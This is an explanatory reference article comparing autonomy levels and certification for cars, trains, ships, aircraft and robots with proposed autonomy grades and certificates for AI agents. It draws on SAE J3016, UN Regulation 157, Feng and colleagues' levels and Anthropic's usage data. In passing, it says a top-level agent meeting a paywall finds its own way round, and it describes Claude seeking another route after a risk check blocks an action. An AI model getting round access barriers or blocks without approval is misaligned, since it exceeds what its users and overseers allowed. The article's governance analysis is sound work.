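# Differences between autonomous vehicles or robots and general-purpose AI agents, and what they mean for certification by autonomy level

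## What autonomy levels and certificates mean for vehicles and robots

An autonomy level is a grade that describes how a machine and a human divide a task between them. Carmakers, railways, shipping regulators, aviation authorities and surgical roboticists all use such grades, and in some of these fields the grade helps determine which rules a product must meet before it goes on sale. Now that language models can act on files, websites and payments, several authors have proposed grading them in the same way and certifying them by grade. Whether that can work depends on how closely this software resembles a car or a robot in the ways that matter to a certifier. Levels and certificates are easy to confuse, so this section begins with the fields that already have both.

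### How SAE J3016 grades driving

The best-known scheme is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE, an engineering association that writes standards for cars and aircraft, published the first version in 2014. SAE took most of that version from a set of levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a level for full automation.

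The scheme starts from what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It consists of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. So even at the highest level, the grade covers only the driving, and someone else chooses the destination. In a ride-hailing fleet, software may pick routes and even destinations, but for purposes that a human dispatcher has set.

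When the system fails, or road conditions change beyond what its designers planned for, a human or the system itself has to respond. SAE calls this response the fallback. A human performs it by taking over the driving or by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. An automated system performs it by reaching such a stop on its own, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

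The last term, operational design domain (ODD), means the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. One of SAE's examples is a system for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. Another is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

SAE then assigns a level by asking five things. Does the system handle either steering or speed? Does it handle both at once? Does it also watch the road and respond to events? Does it perform the fallback? Does an ODD limit it? The answers give the levels:

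- At Level 0 the human does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking leaves the level at 0, because it steps in only for a moment.
- At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- At Level 2 the system does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD. The human may look away but must take over when the system issues a request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after that request.
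- At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so nobody needs to stand ready. It still has an ODD.
- At Level 5 the system drives without an ODD, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage.

Honda was the first to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, and Waymo the first to offer Level 4 taxis, in 2020, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

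The step from Level 3 to Level 4 affects the human most. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself nearly every time, but it is still Level 3 because a person must be there for the other times. Remote advice does not lower the level. If a Level 4 taxi stops before an object and a remote worker looks through its cameras and confirms that the object is an empty bag, the taxi is still Level 4 because the system is still doing the driving.

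### A level describes a feature and an intention

SAE assigns levels to features, and only while they are engaged, although people speak of "a Level 3 car". The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and Level 4 valet parking, and it is at Level 0 when the driver switches everything off. The four features may share much of their hardware and software.

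SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do and what role it expects the human to play. As a result, a prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even with a test driver supervising it throughout. A person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of an engaged Level 3 system still counts as the person responsible for taking over. A system designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle.

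A higher level does not mean a better or safer system. SAE treats the levels as categories and rejects fractions such as 2.5, but City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese carmakers had been advertising "L2.9 smart driving". The level also does not show how difficult the driving task is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep almost everything unexpected away from them. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather needs far more technical capability. SAE acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating conditions (ODD) are separate dimensions, which its scheme combines into one set of numbers for simplicity. A useful description therefore needs both the level and the ODD.

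J3016 is therefore a vocabulary. It sets no requirements and is not a measure of how well a system performs, so a feature that doesn't meet the Level 4 definition is at another level, and that alone does not make it unsafe. SAE International kept the six levels in the September 2026 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), but gave them plainer descriptors. Level 4, for example, is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The new edition's scope includes an express warning that the document is not a safety standard. SAE also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands and does not govern itself. Other fields kept the word, and "autonomy level" is the common name for all these grades.

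### Levels in other fields

Railways, ships, aircraft, military robots and operating theatres have their own schemes, with different histories and very different weight in law.

| Scheme | What it grades | Grades | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail grades of automation | Which functions of running a train (starting, stopping, doors, emergencies) staff or the system perform | 0 (driver runs on sight) to 4 (no staff on board) | International standard in working use; metros run at Grade 4 |
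| IMO degrees for ships | Whether crew are on board, and whether humans or the ship's own system control it | 1 (decision support, crew aboard) to 4 (fully autonomous) | The International Maritime Organization used them to review its conventions up to 2021; it scheduled a voluntary code for 2026 |
| EASA levels for aviation AI | Who decides, who acts, and how much authority the human keeps | 1A to 3B | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 since 2024; consultation on formal rules opened in late 2025 |
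| ALFUS for unmanned systems | Independence from humans, together with the complexity of the mission and of the environment | 0 to 10 | Descriptive framework from US government work in the 2000s; not an approval test |
| Surgical robot levels | How much of an operation the robot performs or plans | 0 (none) to 5 (full) | Academic proposal of 2017; US regulators clear devices by risk and intended use |

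The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scheme divides work between human and machine differently from J3016. Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Innovative approaches to approval and certification*, set it beside a parallel scale for air traffic management. At Level 1A the human decides and acts with some added information, and at 1B the system lays out feasible options. At 2A the system proposes a solution for the human to evaluate and refine, and at 2B the human chooses which tasks to hand over. At 3A the system works alone inside a set domain, and a human steps in on request or when the system leaves that domain. At 3B no human supervises. In this alignment the machine fully automates perception and analysis at every level, so the levels differ only in decision, execution and authority. In J3016, Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road. The human's role at "Level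 2" can therefore be quite different in the two schemes.

ALFUS is the only scheme in the table whose grade includes the difficulty of the mission and the surroundings. A shuttle that runs in an enclosed area would not score near the top of the ALFUS scale just because it has no driver.

### What a certificate adds to a level

The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* treats a stated level and operating domain as the developer's promise to the public. A certificate is a third party's statement that a named system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Not every country requires one. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, while in Europe an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it.

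UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, shows what third-party approval adds. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which correspond to SAE Level 3, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under it in December 2021. J3016 leaves the operating domain to the manufacturer, but the regulation's original text limited it to a single lane, at most 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. J3016 calls for "at least several seconds" of continued driving after a request to take over, while the regulation gives the driver ten seconds to respond before the system may begin slowing the car to a stop. The regulation also uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for the system's driving, whereas J3016 sets no standard for how well the system must drive. The system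 must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and must record when it was driving. A technical service, which tests on the authority's behalf, runs trials on a track and in real traffic and audits the manufacturer's safety documentation. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval.

The conditions have since loosened. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the regulation now allows 130 km/h and automated lane changes, but each country must first write this into national law, and only a few, such as Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany, have done so. Even so, the market has weakened. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that for a long time worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, and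 S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two models. The limits that made approval possible also made the systems less useful to customers, and this trade-off is likely to be sharper for general-purpose agents, which are sold on their ability to do almost anything.

The level still matters in law because regulators have attached duties to it. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward, while the driver remains responsible with hands-free Level 2 systems, which fall under a separate UN regulation and reach the market more easily. J3016 assigns no liability, since SAE describes the roles it defines as technical, not legal.

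China has tied the level to approval more directly. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) describes GB 44721-2026 as the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, and outside certification bodies will check compliance through track, road and virtual tests, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. The benchmark is again an attentive and skilled driver, and a Level 3 system must also be able to hand control back to the human. The level determines which requirements apply, and the tests check those requirements rather than the level itself, which SAE considers impossible to test for.

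### Five conditions behind a certificate

Certification extends an inspector's findings on a few specimens, examined for a limited time, to thousands of units for years. This inference is sound only if five conditions hold, at least roughly: the system is fixed, its domain is bounded, its function is specified, the evidence predicts how it will perform in service, and the consequences of failure are limited. No standard sets out all five together, and the list is this reference's synthesis, but existing rules support each condition.

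The system has to be fixed because test results apply only to units that match the one the inspector tested. UN Regulation No. 157 ties an approved system to a software identification number, and if a change affects the approved properties, the manufacturer must return to the authority for an extension or a new approval. Chinese carmakers had grown used to selling a car and adding functions month by month through over-the-air updates. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told City News Service that under the new standards any update involving automated driving control must pass safety validation, including road tests. A system can change over its life and still count as fixed in this sense, as long as an inspector can check its identity and changes trigger a new review.

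The bounded domain comes from the operational design domain (ODD) in SAE J3016. Although J3016 is a vocabulary, its definition of Level 3 and Level 4 features comes close to a requirement, because these features monitor their ODD limits while engaged and prevent operation outside them. An ODD can have many dimensions, such as road type, weather, light and lane markings, and it can tolerate small lapses. For example, a highway system that needs clear lane lines may keep operating across a short faded stretch. Level 5 has no ODD, but SAE still limits it to roads and to conditions that a typically skilled driver could handle in a conventional vehicle. A bounded domain can therefore be very large, provided someone can tell what lies inside it.

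A certifier also needs to know what the system is for. Aviation makes this explicit. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a process that begins with the functions of the aircraft, allocates them to particular systems, and refines them into requirements for individual pieces of software and hardware. They also apply the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. It asks the applicant to show three things:

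1. The defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs (intent).
2. The implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions (correctness).
3. Anything beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect (innocuity).

Correctness and innocuity are both relative to a defined behaviour, so an applicant who cannot define that behaviour cannot argue for either. Machine learning already makes this difficult in narrow aircraft components, because what such a component does depends largely on training data rather than a written specification. Luettig and colleagues give this as one reason why current aerospace standards do not directly apply to machine learning.

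The fourth condition is that the evidence must predict behaviour in service. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). Claiming with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ requires this probability to be at most 5%, which takes about T = 3/λ failure-free hours. The usual aviation target for a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion per flight hour, so testing alone would take three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of flight. This is why authorities also examine how the manufacturer developed the system, how much redundancy it has, and whether any single fault could bring it down. The calculation is also valid only if the system does not change during or after the test and the test has a similar demand profile to service, meaning that each kind of situation comes up about as often. A million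 kilometres on dry motorways give little information about snow. China's mix of track, road and virtual tests is one way to cover situations that ordinary driving seldom produces.

Even good evidence leaves some chance of failure, so the last condition is that a failure does limited harm. In aviation, the safety engineer lists the failure conditions, grades each from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and sets a maximum probability per flight hour that falls as severity rises. The design must meet the limit for every condition. The same software can therefore face very different requirements depending on where it is used. Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, a small neural-network system that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's electronics from the relation between its current and voltage. If it fails to detect any lamps in the cabin lighting, there is no safety effect,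 because the emergency lights give enough illumination. In the emergency lighting, the same failure is hazardous, so the system falls under the strictest assurance level and must have dissimilar, redundant parts.

For cars, the main limit on harm is the minimal risk condition. A car in trouble can nearly always do something to reduce the danger, and the Chinese standard sets strict baselines for such manoeuvres. The autonomy level also matters most to certification here. A Level 2 car has an attentive driver who can keep a fault from causing a crash, but a Level 4 car has only its own fallback, so the certifier has to require more of it.

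Each of the five conditions can be met in part, and a regime can make up for weakness in one with strength in another. For example, the airport shuttle has no human to catch its mistakes, but it runs on a track, so there are very few mistakes it can make.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it act on things such as files, websites, payments or program code. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness contains the standing instructions (the prompts), the tools, any memory from earlier sessions, the permissions, and the steps that need human approval.

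Suppose someone asks an agent to find out whether a supplier has charged twice for the same order and, if so, to request a refund. The harness first gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model then generates either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for the supplier's invoices. The harness checks the request against the permissions, prompts the user for approval if its settings require that, and runs the search. It adds the results to the model's input and calls the model again. The model may then request the payment records, and later it may draft and send an email. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

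The harness and its settings therefore determine most of the division of work between agent and human. One setting can hold every email until the user approves it, while another lets the same model send emails without asking. Just as one car can offer features at several J3016 levels, one model can run at several levels of autonomy, so a grade for the model alone would leave out most of what the grade is meant to describe. A certificate would have to name the model, the harness and the tools, which often belong to different companies.

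Agents also differ in how many tasks they accept. A single-purpose agent accepts only a fixed set of tasks, such as rescheduling a clinic's appointments. The builder of a general-purpose agent supplies broad tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and the user later decides what to do with them.

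## Proposals to grade AI agents in the same way

General-purpose agents are hard to regulate by use because their users decide what they do. Rules for particular uses, such as the stricter duties that the EU AI Act places on hiring and law enforcement software, suit systems that do one job. Rules based on capability, often estimated from training compute, do not account for how much control the user keeps. For these two reasons, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief that the think tank interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that it is better to grade autonomy. A person and a machine divide the work whether the task is a tax return or a software patch, so the same autonomy scale could apply across the agent's different uses.

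J3016 is a strong precedent because legislators and approval authorities built rules around it even though it is only a vocabulary. A scale for agents could therefore be useful even if it did not show by itself whether an agent is safe. It would only have to define who does what, and other rules could set the requirements.

Grades might also help before any such rules exist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, warn that without gradations regulators may hold very different agents to identical standards, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, expect assessors to use an agent's level to decide what to focus on. They would focus on long-term planning if the agent runs mostly alone, and on how it decides when to consult the user if it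 doesn't. Soder and colleagues add that if the law requires more care from developers of agents that run alone, those developers have a reason to build approval steps and monitoring tools.

### What each scheme grades

Of these proposals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale is the closest to SAE's. It runs from A.0 to A.5 and grades how far a system depends on its principal, the person or group it acts for. At A.1 the system automates a single task. At A.2 it automates several, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them. At A.5 nobody oversees it, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system is contained, aligned and limited in capability. A.4 is only a loose match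 for SAE's Level 4, because a Level 4 car must reach a safe stop by itself when it leaves its operating domain, whereas an A.4 agent falls back on its principal, as a Level 3 car does.

Autonomy is only one of four dimensions in this scheme. Efficacy (E.0 to E.5) combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent affects the world only through human intermediaries. Goal complexity (GC.0 to GC.5) reflects how many subgoals the agent has to sequence and balance, and generality (G.0 to G.5) the breadth of tasks it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then profile four systems, including these three:

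| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 language model | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and the tool-using language model are both graded A.3 for autonomy, although AlphaGo can affect only a Go board and the language model can operate a computer. A certifier who saw only the grade would learn almost nothing about the harm either system could do. J3016 has the same weakness, as the airport shuttle shows, but at least all its grades refer to driving.

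Feng and colleagues grade the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, yet it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. To show that the level is a design choice, they hold the model, the tools and the computer constant and give the agent the same request at each level, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022:

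- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request.
- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and work, and the user can edit the plan or take over any of the agent's work.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but seeks the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can comment and pause the agent, though perhaps not take over.
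- At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it needs a password, cannot get past a failure, or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

If an article is behind a paywall, for example, a Level 2 agent reports this and lets the user decide whether to pay or skip it, a Level 4 agent requests a login and moves on if it doesn't get one, and a Level 5 agent finds a way round by itself. Unlike in J3016, the "user" in Feng and colleagues' scheme is whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A Level 1 agent operated by other software could therefore run with no human involved, so a low grade does not guarantee human oversight.

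Soder and colleagues grade agents to decide who is liable for harm. They draw on British law, where the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers civil liability and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers criminal liability. The 2024 Act has two modes. In one, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is not liable for speeding or running a red light while the automated system is engaged. The "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is liable for those offences, while the user keeps duties such as having insurance and making sure passengers wear seat belts. In the other, nobody on board has to supervise, and the developer or manufacturer is liable for every driving offence. Compulsory insurance pays victims quickly, and the insurer then recovers the money from the party best placed to prevent the harm.

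For agents, the brief proposes five levels based on how general the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Users would tend to bear liability at Levels 1 to 3, where they are still in charge, and liability would shift away from them at Levels 4 and 5, though the brief's summary starts that shift at Level 3. Strict liability, which applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution, might suit Level 5. At Level 4, whether it fits would depend on how much built-in checks, such as limits on the sites an agent can visit, reduce the risk.

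Soder and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Cars pose an obvious risk to life and, unlike many agents, operate in a "somewhat bounded domain". There was also little evidence that the Act's liability rules have the intended effects, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads when the brief came out in April 2025. More important for certification, the Act requires authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself, and no comparable regime exists for agents. An agent's user therefore has to judge the product without the kind of approval that a car's occupant can rely on. They also warn of moral hazard, since people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents, believing someone else would pay, if less control always meant less liability. The levels are also hard to apply, because a benchmark for them would have to cover the agent's capabilities, its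 tools and how people interact with it. Courts can identify a driver by who controls the steering, acceleration and braking, but the brief lists the equivalent for agents as a question for research.

### The autonomy certificate, step by step

Only Feng and colleagues go on to propose a certificate for the level itself. It would be a digital document that states the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. The procedure has five steps:

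1. The developer writes an autonomy case, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a given context.
2. The developer submits the case and a working copy of the agent, privately deployed for testing, to a third party. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.
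3. The third party runs its own private evaluations to check the claims in the case.
4. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate for that level, which stays with the agent's metadata so that other developers and other agents can read it. If it fails, the developer revises the agent, the case or both.
5. Any change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then go through the procedure again. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. For minor updates the review may be quicker.

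The certificate would be narrower than a vehicle approval. UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for how a Level 3 car must drive, whereas an autonomy certificate would state only how independently an agent may act, so a badly made Level 2 agent could hold one. Feng and colleagues therefore think the autonomy case could support a safety case. For instance, it might be easier to argue that an agent is safe in a high-stakes setting if it must consult its user before acting. They also expect the certificate to help developers who combine agents, because a system of only Level 1 agents would wait for an operator, and one of only Level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

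Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, human or simulated, helps the agent on request. It measures the least user involvement with which the agent reaches a success threshold T, rather than how often the agent succeeds alone, as an ordinary benchmark does. The agent works alone in the first round and is at Level 5 if it reaches T on all the main tasks. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at Level 4. If that is not enough, the user adds the feedback typical of Level 3, and so on down the scale. The user logs every involvement, and the evaluator assigns the level from the logs of the successful round. An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the expected level and moving up or down.

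An agent's level depends on the threshold T. Suppose an agent scores 70% alone, 85% with a user who approves and rejects, and 93% with a user who also gives advice. It is at Level 3 if T is 90% and at Level 4 if T is 80%. A certificate would have to state the threshold and the tasks along with the level.

The test also doesn't match the scheme's definition of autonomy. The definition concerns how far the developer designed the agent to work without a user, while the test measures how little help the agent needs. An agent that never seeks help and often makes mistakes may need a collaborator to reach the threshold, and so be graded Level 2, yet in service it would carry on alone like a Level 5 agent. Grading an agent too low is the worst kind of error for a certificate meant as a ceiling. A third party that tested the autonomy case properly could catch the error, since the case must show that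 the agent goes no higher than its level. But it would do so by testing when the agent stops, and the result of the assisted evaluation would add little. SAE avoided the problem by letting the manufacturer declare the level. Whether a third party could do better for a general-purpose agent depends on the differences examined in the following sections.

### One coding agent under three schemes

The grades below come from applying each scheme's published criteria to an invented case. An agent works on a company's software through a command line, where it can edit files, run tests, install packages and publish changes. A user instructs it to repair a broken login page. In one configuration, the harness holds every edit and command until the user approves it. In the other, the harness approves everything automatically. The model, tools, prompts and request are the same in both.

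| Scheme | Approval of each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.3 or A.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 2 or 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Soder and colleagues | Level 3 or lower | Level 4 |

All three grades tend to rise, which counts in favour of the analogy, but the exact grades are less certain. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, automatic approval means A.3 if the agent still brings critical decisions to the user, and A.4 if it finishes the whole job alone within that one codebase. Goal complexity and generality correctly stay the same. Efficacy is harder to grade. With approvals, every effect passes through a person, so the environment counts as mediated. Without them, no person mediates the effects, but a codebase is not physical either, and the scheme has no column for software that acts directly on other software.

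Feng and colleagues state that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Such an agent is not Level 4, even though they call the user of a Level 4 agent an "approver", because a Level 4 agent involves its user only to clear a blocker. A user who reads each change and sometimes rewrites it is a collaborator, and one who only comments or refuses is closer to a consultant. When approval is automatic, the agent is Level 4 if it stops only for blockers and Level 3 if it also brings design choices to the user. It cannot be Level 5 while the user can interrupt and redirect it.

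Under Soder and colleagues' scheme, changing the approval setting affects liability. A user who approves each command is clearly in charge, even though the agent's broad tools raise its grade. Once approval is automatic, the agent is at about Level 4 and some liability moves to the developer, so the user has reduced their own liability by switching off their own checks. In a British car, by contrast, the occupant gains protection only by engaging a system that a regulator has authorised. The brief's answer to this moral hazard is that neither side should escape responsibility completely and that users owe care in choosing and overseeing an agent. On that view, turning off approvals on a server that customers depend on could be negligent.

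### How users set the level in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published data on how often people change this setting. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is the public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls there and used Claude to rate each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. These calls cover many kinds of agent but show only isolated actions. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions, but only for a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

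At the time, Claude Code's default was manual approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

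That reading is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic notes that some of the rise may come from people changing the default to suit their preferences. Interruptions might also have increased because the agent made more errors.

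The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across new model releases, whereas each release should have produced a jump if the model's ability alone determined autonomy. Anthropic concludes that autonomy comes from the model, the user and the product together. The model contributes partly by stopping: Claude Code sought clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the same product behaves like a Level 3 agent when it offers a choice and can behave like a Level 4 agent when it seeks approval.

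In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and Claude rated only 0.8% of actions irreversible. These figures seem reassuring, but Anthropic could not inspect the data by hand for privacy reasons or see any later review by customers. Because the sample consists of single calls, long coding jobs, which make many calls, count heavily in it. The study covers only a few months from late 2025 and one provider, which has a commercial interest in the result.

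Its premise has since changed as well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, after which Claude looks for another route. Anthropic reports that in its tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Simon Willison, a software blogger, accepts that it is better than constant prompts, because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. None of the three schemes has an obvious place for an arrangement in which most users have little to approve, some of the agent's actions are blocked, and the company that sells the agent decides what counts as risky.

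### Where the parallel with J3016 stops

An agent's level depends on a setting, but this doesn't prevent grading, since a J3016 level also depends on which feature the driver has engaged. An agent also keeps the level its developer designed for when a user approves commands without reading them, just as a car keeps its level when the driver falls asleep.

Cars and agents differ in what the user can choose. A car's manufacturer has declared a level for each of its few features, whereas an agent's user can often let it edit files freely but require approval for commands, add a new tool halfway through a task, or tell it to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Each combination divides the work differently, and there may be no declared level or test for it. A certificate could cover a few fixed configurations, as a vehicle approval covers particular features, but it would not apply to an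 agent whose user had chosen a different configuration.

The human's duty is also less clear. No rule like the ten-second takeover period for Level 3 drivers sets when an agent's user must watch or how soon they must reply. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, cites an experiment in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over, and others hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go. The survey also finds that researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. J3016 divides one defined task, driving, whereas the agent schemes divide "all tasks" or "the task", meaning whatever the user requests.

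## Operating domains and open-ended tasks

A certificate has to state where it applies, which is difficult when an agent's task is whatever the user requests. For a driving feature, the operational design domain (ODD) defines that scope. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, uses SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function".

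The definition concerns what the designers intended, so a car may drive badly within its ODD, and it may also drive well in conditions the ODD excludes. The definition covers only conditions, not tasks, because every feature in J3016 does all or part of the same driving task. An agent's tasks vary as much as its surroundings, so its domain has to cover both. For both cars and agents, an operating domain can be defined as the set of situations in which the designers intend the system to work, where a situation is a task together with its surroundings.

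Three questions decide whether such a set can support a certificate:

- Can someone describe the domain, so that an outsider could take any situation and decide whether it belongs?
- Can the system detect that it has left the domain, using only what it can sense, and soon enough to respond?
- Can anything keep the system inside, either by preventing an exit or by bringing the system to a safe state after one?

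Guidance from the University of York sets similar requirements for self-driving vehicles. The vehicle must operate safely within its defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then either hand control back to a driver or reach a minimal risk condition. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

An operating limit can be easy to state but hard for a system to detect, and some limits can be enforced without detection. A rule against driving on black ice is simple, but a car may detect the ice only when its wheels slip. Barriers keep an airport shuttle on its track, so it needs no sensor to check that it is still there.

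### A geofenced robotaxi

A company might run Level 4 taxis in one city centre, on streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, at any hour but never in snow or dense fog. A geofence, a boundary on a digital map, marks the area.

This domain is mostly easy to describe. The company can list the streets and define dense fog by a visibility distance. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* outlines an ISO specification with a hierarchy of static and dynamic attributes for writing such descriptions in a common form, so that the company, the city and the tester read them the same way. The specification is mainly for Levels 3 and 4.

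The car can detect the edge of the area by comparing its position with the map. Weather takes more judgement, though the car can measure how much fog shortens the range of its sensors. Detection is least reliable in situations that nobody thought to list. If a street festival fills the road, the car has to recognise that the scene is unlike anything it can handle, and it may fail to.

The route planner can keep the car inside the area by rejecting any trip that goes beyond the fence, but it cannot prevent changes in the weather. If snow starts halfway through a trip, the car leaves its domain while still inside the area, and it has to pull over. This is acceptable because a car at the kerb is usually safer than a moving one.

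The domain also determines what the company must test. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* explains that the scenarios a vehicle may meet depend on its ODD. A shuttle on a fixed urban route has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a system for dry, divided motorways mostly doesn't.

### What 275 million miles can show

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the human record in the US, where road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

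The rule that gave three billion hours for aircraft also works for miles. Let F be the probability of a death in a given mile. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a fleet has to drive n miles without a death, where (1 − F)^n = 0.05. So n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F), which is almost exactly 3/F when F is very small. With F = 1.09/100,000,000, n is about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a single death. Google's fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would require observing about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per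 100 million miles, so the 3/F rule gives only about four million miles for them. The difficulty is therefore greatest for the rarest and worst outcomes.

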